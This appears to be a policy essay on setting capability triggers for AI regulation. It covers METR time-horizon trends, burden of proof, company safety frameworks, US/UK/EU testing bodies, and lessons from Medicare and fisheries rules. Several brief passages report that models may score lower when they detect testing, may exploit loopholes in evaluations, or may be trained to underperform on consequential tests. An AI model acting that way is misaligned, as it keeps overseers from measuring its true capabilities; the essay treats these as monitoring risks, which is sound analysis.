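*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) reported a doubling time of seven months when METR introduced the measure. An official who relied on that figure in March 2025 and expected a 12-month lag before the response would have set the trigger at 30 percent of the level of concern. At the current pace, models go from that trigger to the level of concern in about six months, so the response would arrive about six months late.

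Suppose a government is worried about models that can do software tasks requiring 160 hours of human work, roughly a month full-time. If it needs 12 months to respond, the trigger should be set at 16 hours. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, so this trigger would already have fired. If the trend holds, models will reach 160 hours in about nine months, and a government that starts now will be late unless it finds a faster response or adopts a temporary one.

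All of this assumes steady growth, which is doubtful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up its own development. Its main finding, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The 3.6-month doubling time presumably already reflects some of that acceleration. But if it halved again, to 1.8 months, 12 months would contain 6.7 doublings, and the trigger would have to be set at about a hundredth of the level of concern.

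The calculation also assumes that the indicator tracks the danger. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon is little evidence about biological weapons and may exaggerate what models can do in messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap is growing, as Naam finds, a trigger based on METR's scale would fire too early. If it were constant, officials could account for it by stating their level of concern on that scale.

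The doubling time is better established than any single reading. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, horizons take more than four months to grow by that factor. Equal multiples also don't always mean equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that AI got from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. The relationship between horizon and difficulty is more regular above 30 minutes, so this matters less for a trigger at 16 hours.

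METR does not measure every notable model and publishes results only for public ones, so a developer may pass the trigger internally before anyone outside knows. The wait for the next test also shortens the warning, because it is part of the decision lag. With quarterly tests, horizons can grow by nearly 80 percent between one test and the next.

A large buffer means restricting models early. A government that needed 24 months would have to set its trigger at about 1.6 hours, which OpenAI's o3 had passed by April 2025, so it would in effect be restricting models from the start. It could delay the restrictions by using two triggers. At 16 hours, officials would draft the rule and developers would start building protections, and at 90 hours the rule would take effect within three months. A false alarm at 16 hours would waste some preparation but would not keep any product off the market.

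### Who decides that a model has reached the threshold

A developer knows its model best but has the most to lose if the trigger fires, while an outside judge has less at stake but depends on the developer for evidence. When METR assessed Anthropic, it had unusually good access, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers, so readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

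A trigger can work on those terms if the judge may announce, without the developer's approval, that a model has reached the threshold. The developer can then protect its secrets but not suppress the result. This still requires trust in the judge, so the policy should name one in advance and set a deadline for the decision. METR and Anthropic researchers both remained uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, and without a deadline such uncertainty could delay a decision indefinitely.

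The judge also needs a scoring rule. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a trigger fires when a model "can do two-hour tasks", lawyers could disagree about whether GPT-5 had met it. The policy has to specify the set of tasks, the number of attempts, the success rate, and whether testers may switch off the model's refusals and give it extra tools.

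### Who has to prove what

Whether a test result fires a trigger can depend on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and METR's best estimate of its time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Suppose the trigger is 16 hours. If a regulator has to show that the model is above it, the trigger has not fired, because the true value could be as low as 5.3 hours. If the developer has to show that the model is below it, the trigger has fired, because the true value could be as high as 66 hours. At the current rate of growth, that interval spans about 13 months of progress, which is longer than the 12-month buffer.

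The wording of a trigger also determines what happens when nobody runs the test. If restrictions apply only when a model is "shown to be dangerous", an untested model stays unrestricted, so a developer gains by withholding access to it and a ministry saves money by not testing. If restrictions apply whenever danger "cannot be ruled out", an untested model stays restricted, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a good test.

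Taken literally, though, "cannot be ruled out" would stop every model, since no test can exclude a capability completely, so the policy has to name a test that counts as ruling it out. Karnofsky suggests working backwards from a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could carry out within about a year. For biological weapons, that could be the laboratory trial with a harmless stand-in. Evaluators can first run a cheaper test that any model capable of passing the limit eval would also pass. If a model fails the cheaper test, they don't need to run the limit eval.

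As models improve, they pass the easier tests and testers have to move to harder ones. A model that passed even the limit eval might still lack the dangerous capability, because success under controlled conditions does not guarantee success in the real world. But testers would have no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and adopt the protections even if they are costly.

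Who bears the burden of proof should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If missing a danger would do far more harm than a false alarm, as in the earlier worked example, the developer should have to rule the danger out. If the potential harm is modest and easy to reverse, the regulator can reasonably carry the burden.

### How companies' thresholds score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction and governance of the process. They scored each criterion from 0, for no mention, to 100 percent.

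Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI at 33. The median was 18, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54, so much of the shortfall comes from companies choosing not to adopt practices that others already use.

Eight of the twelve scored 10 percent or less on numerical risk thresholds. Many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". Several of the numbers given describe the disaster to be avoided. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, cites more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, and OpenAI cites thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Those figures help people agree on what matters, but a trigger based on them would fire after the catastrophe.

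Four companies scored 50 percent, the highest score any company received, on their commitment to halt development if protections fall short. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Meta promised to stop if its protections failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise might not apply if a rival had an equally dangerous model. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. Anthropic's May 2025 policy committed it to pausing training, but the February 2026 version, which Stelling and colleagues did not score, removed its promise to pause unilaterally. The other eight companies scored 25 percent or less. METR counted nine frameworks with halting conditions, but it recorded only whether the conditions existed, while Stelling and colleagues also scored how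 firm they were.

The thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research show how much the wording matters. OpenAI's is a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, while its later one refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". If both companies found a twofold speed-up like the one METR reported at Anthropic, it would fall far short of OpenAI's threshold and roughly meet Google DeepMind's old one. Nobody outside Google DeepMind could tell whether it met the new one.

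xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may weaken a published promise while improving what it does internally, but that outsiders can't tell the difference when it gives no reasons.

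The scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful company that publishes little scores below one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. This emphasis on explicit commitments is why Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, although two other ratings ranked Google DeepMind higher. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the United Arab Emirates company that came third.

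Later ratings do not suggest much improvement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on extreme risks from technology, published a new AI Safety Index in July 2026. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reported that seven experts graded nine companies and that Anthropic led in five of the six areas. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (AFP, 2026) reported that the industry as a whole was still failing to address "existential" threats. In the same week, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Here & Now, 2026) described a third-party review that found leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. The index covers far more than thresholds, so its grades are not comparable with the 2025 scores.

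### Rewriting a vague promise

Suppose a ministry has promised, "We will act if risks become significant." The table shows how to turn this promise into a trigger by filling one gap at a time. The danger and all the numbers are invented.

| Draft | What is still missing |
|---|---|
| We will act if risks become significant. | Which risks, and what counts as significant |
| We will act if an AI model can break into company networks. | How many networks, and with how much human help |
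| We will act if a model working alone takes over 8 of the 10 simulated networks in the national test. | A buffer, since 8 is the level of concern |
| We will act if it takes over 3 of the 10. | Who runs the test, on which version, with how many attempts |
| We will act if the testing institute finds that it takes over 3 of the 10, with refusals switched off and five attempts at each. | What happens if the developer withholds the model |
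| We will act if the institute finds this, or if the developer does not provide the model for testing. | What "act" means, and by when |

The move from 8 to 3 comes from the decision lag. The next test may be three months away, the minister needs one month to issue an order, and developers need eight months to build the protections, which makes 12 months in all. If the best models have been gaining about five networks a year, the trigger has to sit at 8 − 5 = 3. The ministry subtracts here because it assumes steady gains on a test with a maximum score, whereas time horizons grow by multiplication. The finished clause might read:

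> Every three months, the national testing institute will test each leading developer's most capable model on ten simulated company networks, with the model's refusals switched off and five attempts at each network. If a model working alone takes control of three or more networks, or if its developer does not provide it for testing, the minister must, within one month, order the developer to put the listed protections in place within a further eight months. The institute will publish each result without needing the developer's approval. It will review the test and the threshold every year, and sooner if any model takes control of eight networks, and will publish its reasons for any change.

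Anyone can now check whether the ministry has kept its promise, but a trigger this precise has weaknesses. The gain of five networks a year is a guess from a short record, and a single new model could jump from two networks to nine. A model that was useless at taking over networks but excellent at tricking employees out of their passwords would never set off the trigger. Precise triggers generally have this weakness, and company frameworks do little to make up for it, since none of the twelve scored above 10 percent on looking for unknown kinds of risk. Once a score has consequences, developers also have a reason to train models to do badly on that test.

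A precise trigger can also expose the company that sets it to fines. If a large developer violates its own framework, California can fine it up to $1 million, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. A violation is easier to prove when a company has promised to act at 3 networks out of 10 than when it has promised to act on "significant" risk, so the law may encourage vagueness unless it also requires specific thresholds.

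Karnofsky accepts rough thresholds because thorough research could take years, during which models might become dangerous. His argument is persuasive as long as someone revises the rough number, which is why the clause requires an annual review with published reasons. The argument is weaker where a bad test would give false reassurance. If nobody can yet design a reasonable test for some danger, the ministry could commit to having one by a stated date and specify which precautions will apply if it misses that date.

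## Building the capacity to monitor, and checking that it exists

A trigger does nothing unless somebody measures the indicator. An unfunded institute and a well-run one that finds no danger can look the same from outside for years, because neither announces anything alarming. An auditor can often tell them apart before anything goes wrong by looking at budgets, statutes and test reports.

### What a monitor needs, and how to check for it

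A monitor needs skilled people, money, computing power, access to models before release, a legal right to information, and a way to reach someone who can make decisions. The need for computing power is easy to overlook. METR runs about 1,000 attempts to measure one model on its software tasks, and it often has to restart some because its equipment fails or a task turns out to be faulty.

| Need | Question for the auditor | Where to look | Bad sign |
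|---|---|---|---|
| People | How many staff can run a capability evaluation, and who leads them? | Staff pages, job adverts, published tests | The director's post keeps changing hands |
| Money | Does this year's budget cover the tests the policy promises? | Appropriations, spending reviews | Much of it is one-off funding |
| Computing power | Can the body run a leading model thousands of times? | Procurement notices, supercomputer allocations | It depends on free credit from the companies it tests |
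| Access before release | Which developers have agreed, for how long, and can they back out? | Published agreements, developers' reports on new models | The newest tests all came after release |
| Right to information | Can the body compel an answer, and what is the penalty for refusing? | The statute | Every duty is voluntary |
| Route to a decision | Who receives the results, and must that person respond? | The statute, ministers' published replies | Officials decide without the results |

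An auditor with time for only one check should look at the date of the monitoring body's latest test. A body that had results for a leading model by the day the model was released must have had early access, staff and working equipment. If its newest results are for a model that the developer has since replaced, it probably lacks at least one of these.

Some of the answers may be secret, and an auditor should record those as unknown. A government with a classified testing programme may be watching the risk closely, but outsiders can't hold it to a promise if they can't see whether it has measured anything.

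### The US, UK and EU bodies compared

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST, the standards agency within the US Commerce Department. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The US and UK funding and staffing comparisons in the table come from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

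| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $15 million in 2026 | Almost six times as much | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | More than three times CAISI's | More than 125 in 2025, many of them on work other than testing |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand access to a model in order to evaluate it |
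| Power to compel information | None | None | Yes, with fines |
| Power to restrict a model | None | None | Can require a developer to restrict or withdraw it |
| Models tested | Tests US and Chinese models; published assessments include several Chinese ones | More than 30 by December 2025 | Developers must test their own; the office can run further tests |

Congress appropriated $10 million of CAISI's $15 million budget. The other $5 million is less secure, because it is half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that this budget is too small for the monitoring the administration has asked CAISI to do, which IFP says includes watching the AI landscape continuously and developing evaluations. In FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Representative Jay Obernolte says CAISI needs close to $100 million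 a year, and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, agrees that it would benefit from more funding. A bill before Congress would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules currently allow, and give it a basis in law.

CAISI's problems go beyond money. It has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, but no company or federal agency has a legal duty to listen to them. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked.

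CAISI's official priorities may not match the job of monitoring either. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for it: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping the international environment for US AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting US systems from adversaries. Testing for dangerous capabilities could fall under some of these, but an official defending a deferral could not cite one that assigns CAISI to watch for a trigger.

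The UK institute also lacks regulatory powers, but it seems to have more influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, but none that CAISI found. This is good evidence that the UK institute tests models before release, but weaker evidence about CAISI, which could have reported its findings privately.

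The EU AI Office has the strongest formal powers of the three. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office could not use these enforcement powers until August 2026, so it has had little time to exercise them. An auditor should rate its right to information highly, but wait for published evaluations before judging its technical skill.

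The ministry in the earlier worked example needed a high chance of both detecting a danger and acting on it. The UK institute looks strongest on detection, but the companies it tests could withdraw their cooperation. The EU can compel cooperation but has yet to show that it can test as well as the UK institute. The United States has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers, so weakness there matters more than it would elsewhere.

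### From compulsory reports to voluntary access in the United States

Between October 2023 and January 2025, the US government had a legal right to information about the largest models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information from industry. Companies had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones. They also had to disclose who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and what they found when they tried to make the model behave dangerously. Because the duty began with training, it covered models companies might never release.

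President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed but not finalized a rule to make the reports regular. The AI Safety Institute remained in place, and the department renamed it CAISI in June 2025. It continued to test models that developers agreed to provide. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* describes three such agreements, which CAISI announced on 5 May 2026 and which cover pre-release evaluations. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the details of the agreements from its website without explanation.

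On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency must develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

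The 2026 order has the same purpose as Biden's 2023 order, and Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) calls them more or less the same plan. But the 2023 order required companies to report during training, while the 2026 order invites them to share a model shortly before release. A developer that declines, or that keeps a model for its own use, does not have to report anything under the 2026 order.

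Public evidence from CAISI shrank at about the same time. In June, Senator Budd wrote to the White House about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results, and asked it to let CAISI keep publishing its research. But NIST has since posted a CAISI assessment of a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, so the reported instruction either had exceptions or did not last. An exception for Chinese models would leave the public knowing more about foreign models than about American ones.

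The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly".

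Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the names of the framework's "trusted partners", and the legal authority for the whole arrangement. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused the entire request in a letter of 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the 30 records total 60 pages and contain no part that the government thought it could release. One of them is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, which the government withheld under the exemptions for classified information, material protected by other statutes, and internal deliberations. When the refusal became public in early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information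 on AI Testing Framework* noted that it came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model on them, and detailed results might show attackers which methods work. But the government could protect the questions while publishing the threshold, the name of the deciding body, and whether each model has passed. METR keeps some of its tasks private and refuses to run them through services that retain data, but it still publishes its method and scores. The public currently has no way to find out whether the framework contains a precise trigger, a deadline, or a response.

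The administration has also acted without relying much on its own testers. Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. CAISI seems to have tested one of them a few days before the withdrawal. According to Transformer, however, the decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the evaluations had little influence on it. In this case, CAISI would meet the testing requirement on the auditor's list but not the requirement for a route to a decision.

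### What the state laws reveal

State laws now supply some of the compulsory reporting that the federal government gave up. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and to report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or the authorities within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks.

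From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will shorten the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, though the audits don't begin until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits could be the most useful part of these laws, because most of the information produced under the other provisions comes from the developer and reflects its own judgement of the risk.

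Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, present SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Companies, which have most of the expertise, choose how to manage the risks and then disclose their evidence, and public bodies check their claims. This is the kind of process rule Casper and colleagues recommend, and it gives auditors new material. When a company releases a model, anyone can compare its report with its framework and see whether it ran the tests it promised.

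The incident reports are less useful as a warning. California counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The definition would exclude a theft in which the weights had been copied but not yet used, although officials would want to know about it at once. Singer and colleagues accept that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and that it needs a stronger set of organisations able to evaluate models.

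The largest gap is in monitoring models that a company uses only internally. California law requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, the public can't obtain either through a records request, and the law gives the state no right to test the model. METR's review of Anthropic covered work inside the company, but only because Anthropic agreed to it.

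How much this hides depends on how long companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Suppose they do so for six months. At METR's current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons grow about threefold in that time, so a monitor that tests only released models measures about a third of the true level. The delay also adds to the decision lag. A government that needs 12 months to respond and sees models six months late has to allow for 18 months of growth, or five doublings. In the earlier example, where the danger arises at 160 hours, it would have to lower its trigger from 16 hours to 5.

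### Why the tests are losing their grip

Even with better access, a monitor would still have the problem that tests saturate. Once models succeed at nearly all of a test's tasks, it can no longer distinguish a very capable model from a moderately capable one. By early 2026 METR's software tasks were close to this point. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set contained few very long tasks and that METR had often estimated, rather than measured, how long people would need for those. That is why the range for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide.

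In November Kinniment and colleagues moved to longer tasks and added some whose answers a computer can't check. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested, but they did worse where the work called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The second result is a problem for monitors, who can't yet hand the writing of new tests to the models they are testing.

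People therefore have to write the harder tests, and the cost rises as models become more capable. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of a modest addition to METR's set, 50 new tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take at least 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

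At the current pace, the best public models would succeed at half of such tasks within about a month of METR's November report. To stay ahead for another year, METR would need tasks about ten times as long. At the same hourly rate, the human attempts alone would cost about $10 million, as much as Congress gave CAISI for all its work this year. Each attempt would also take one person eight working weeks. A monitor could save money by using fewer tasks or by asking experts to estimate how long the tasks take, but both make the result less certain.

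The guesses can change the results substantially. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR's method leaves out, raises the estimated horizons by 28 to 47 percent. He could check this because METR publishes its data and code, and he asked for more data to test whether METR had used more skilled people on its harder tasks. Nobody outside the US government can run similar checks on its classified tests.

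Test scores are also a weaker guide to real use than they appear. METR has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program scores it. Scores can also understate what a model can do if it detects that it is being tested, and Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations.

An inconclusive test can still be useful if the developer bears the burden of proof. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released the models with extra safeguards.

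### One team and ten models

Even a good test is of little use if the results arrive after the next model is released. There is usually enough time to test a single developer's models between releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about 11 weeks after Opus 4.5, and a METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. But the estimated time horizon rose from about five hours to about 12 between those two models, and a ministry that tested every three months, as in the invented clauses, could have missed one of them. It would do better to test each new model when it is released.

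The timetable gets much tighter when several developers release models at once. In the 20 weeks from 19 December 2025 to 8 May 2026, METR added results for seven new models to its public record and named three other recent models it had not measured. That makes ten models, or one every two weeks. The table shows how much work they would create for a monitor checking for one danger or three, if each check takes as long as METR's.

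| | One week per check | Two weeks per check |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models, one danger | 10 weeks of work | 20 weeks of work |
| Ten models, three dangers | 30 weeks of work | 60 weeks of work |
| Teams needed to check for all three within 20 weeks | 2 | 3 |

At two weeks per check, a single team looking for one danger would need all 20 weeks to finish its 10 checks. If it looked for three dangers, it would finish only 10 of the 30 checks in that time. These figures are optimistic, because one to two weeks is METR's minimum, and a laboratory trial with volunteers would take far longer than a software test.

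The federal framework's 30-day access period is also short for this work. One team could check a model for one danger in two weeks, leaving officials about two weeks to interpret the result and decide. Checking for three dangers in turn would take six weeks, and the model would be on sale before the last result came in. The monitor would need three teams working in parallel, or earlier access.

Governments can share the load. CAISI and the UK institute have already agreed to share research and testing. If they divided the ten models equally and trusted each other's results, each would receive one model every four weeks.

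The wording of the trigger determines whether models can go on sale while they wait to be tested. If they can, a monitor with only one team of testers would leave most of the dangers unchecked. If they can't, the same shortage would delay releases by months, giving developers a strong reason to ask the government to hire more testers.

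## Making sure the response follows when a trigger is met

Better testing makes it more likely that a danger will be detected, but it doesn't make a minister who receives a clear test result more likely to act in time. The minister tends to become less likely to act just when action is needed, because by then millions of people may be using the product that the minister promised to restrict.

### Why a promised response looks different when it falls due

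Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A response that looked right in advance no longer seems worth carrying out when the time comes, and people can predict this. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate it with a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody build houses there, but once the houses exist, dams and levees to protect them are worth their cost. People who know this build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. Nobody would believe the government if it announced beforehand that it would never build them.

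Their general argument needs only two periods. The government chooses a policy in each, p₁ and p₂, and people make decisions in each, x₁ and x₂. S is the value of the whole outcome to society. A government that waits until the second period to choose p₂ takes x₁ as fixed and picks the policy for which

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) + ∂S/∂p₂ = 0.

A government that could commit itself at the start would also count the effect of p₂ on what people do in the first period, because they act on what they expect. That adds another term to the left-hand side:

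(∂x₁/∂p₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The two governments choose the same policy only if this term is zero. In the AI case, p₂ is the promised restriction and x₁ is whether developers prepare for it.

Suppose a developer can build protections in advance at a cost of 4. Without them its model will do harm of 30, and taking the finished model off the market would cost society 50. A minister who faces a finished, unprotected model compares 50 with 30 and leaves it on sale. The developer foresees this and saves its 4, so society loses 30. If the minister had no choice but to withdraw the model, the developer would build the protections and society would lose only 4. (All the numbers are invented.)

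In Kydland and Prescott's analysis, time inconsistency arises even though officials understand their policy's effects and care about the whole future. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising this result is, since it holds even among identical households with no conflict of interest. Lobbying and elections make the problem worse, but honest officials would face it without them.

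Breaking a promise to respond is sensible if new evidence shows that the danger is smaller than officials thought, since monitoring is meant to reveal this. But if the only change since then is that the promise has become harder to keep, and the people who made it could have predicted that, they have a poor excuse for breaking it.

### Medicare's funding warning

Since 2003, Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has had a funding trigger with a defined indicator, threshold and monitor, as well as named actors and deadlines for the response. Dedicated sources such as payroll taxes and premiums pay for part of the programme, and the government's general revenue pays for the rest. Every year, Medicare's trustees project whether general revenue will exceed 45 percent of spending in the current fiscal year or any of the next six. If they project this in two consecutive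 reports, they issue a funding warning. The president must then propose legislation within 15 days of submitting the next budget, and Congress must consider it under fast-track rules.

The Medicare trigger has achieved almost nothing. The trustees issued 11 warnings between 2007 and 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022). President Bush answered the first with a proposal in 2008, but no president answered any of the others, and Congress passed no law in response. The Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) contains the ninth warning in a row and the sixteenth overall. The warnings stopped between 2014 and 2017, but the trustees attributed this mainly to the 2010 health reform and slower spending growth.

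Presidents have treated the requirement as optional. When Bush signed the law, he wrote that he would interpret it in line with his constitutional power to recommend whatever measures he judged necessary. The Obama administration called the requirement advisory. The Congressional Research Service doubts the constitutional argument and reports that no court has accepted its broadest form, but presidents have not submitted the proposals.

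Either chamber of Congress can suspend the fast-track rules with a simple majority. The House did so in July 2008, five months after Bush sent his proposal, until the end of that Congress, and again in January 2009 for another two years. Even when the rules apply, they guarantee only that Congress will have an opportunity to consider a bill. If Congress passes nothing, Medicare's spending continues as before.

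The indicator was also poor. On 2012 estimates, general revenue paid for 50.5 percent of the programme. Congress could have lowered that share to 45 percent by raising payroll taxes by $32.5 billion or cutting hospital spending by $59 billion. Neither would have saved general revenue, because payroll taxes pay for most hospital care. Critics add that the indicator penalises the programme when patients move from hospital wards to outpatient clinics. Legislators may therefore have had good reasons to disregard the warnings, but in more than twenty years they have not replaced or abolished the indicator.

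### The formula for doctors' pay

Unlike the funding warning, Medicare's formula for paying doctors had an automatic response. Congress adopted the formula, called the Sustainable Growth Rate, in 1997 to stop spending on doctors' services from growing faster than the economy. If spending went over the target, the formula cut the fees Medicare paid to every doctor, and Congress didn't have to vote for the cut.

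The formula did cut fees by about 5 percent in 2002, but Congress blocked every cut after that. Norris (2020), in *What was the Medicare 'doc fix' legislation?*, counts 17 temporary laws that stopped the cuts between 2003 and 2014. Some delayed them only briefly. One of the last raised fees by 0.5 percent for just three months, and its successor froze them for a year (Congressional Research Service, *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System*, 2014).

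Postponing a cut made the next one bigger because the formula compared total spending over many years with a cumulative target, and an override left the accumulated excess in place. By April 2015 the cut due had reached 21 percent, and Congress repealed the formula, as *SGR Repealed In Historic Bipartisan Agreement* (2015) reports. *Repealing and Replacing the SGR* (2015), a summary of the repeal bill by House Ways and Means Committee Democrats, who supported it, put the cost of the temporary patches at nearly $170 billion.

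Doctors had well-organised associations and patients in every congressional district, while few people would campaign for lower fees. The cuts were also hard to defend: a doctor who ordered fewer tests lost as much per service as one who ordered more, because the formula responded to the national total. Still, the automatic cut had more effect than the funding warning, because Congress had to pass a law each time to stop it and usually looked for savings elsewhere to cover the cost.

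### Harvest control rules in fisheries

Fisheries managers are tempted every year to put off cutting catches, because a crew that stays in port loses income now, while the benefit of a larger fish stock comes later and may go to someone else. A harvest control rule is a formula, set in advance, that turns the estimated size of the stock into a permitted catch. For many groundfish off the US Pacific coast, managers compare the stock with the size it would be if it had never been fished. They allow the full catch above 40 percent of that size and reduce it in a straight line below that, reaching zero at 10 percent. At 25 percent, crews may take about half of what they could take at 40.

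US law backs such rules by limiting discretion. Since Congress amended the main fisheries statute in 2006, the regional councils that manage fishing in federal waters have had to set annual catch limits no higher than their scientific committees recommend. When the government declares a stock overfished, the council has two years to prepare a plan to rebuild it. If the council fails to do so, the commerce secretary must write the plan.

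Fishery managers do carry out the required responses, even when they cause hardship. Alaska's rule for red king crab in Bristol Bay requires at least 8.4 million mature females before the fishery can open. Surveys found fewer in 2021 and 2022, and the state closed the fishery for both seasons. It reopened in 2023, after the count recovered. Nationwide, the federal fisheries agency counted 50 rebuilt stocks between 2000 and 2023.

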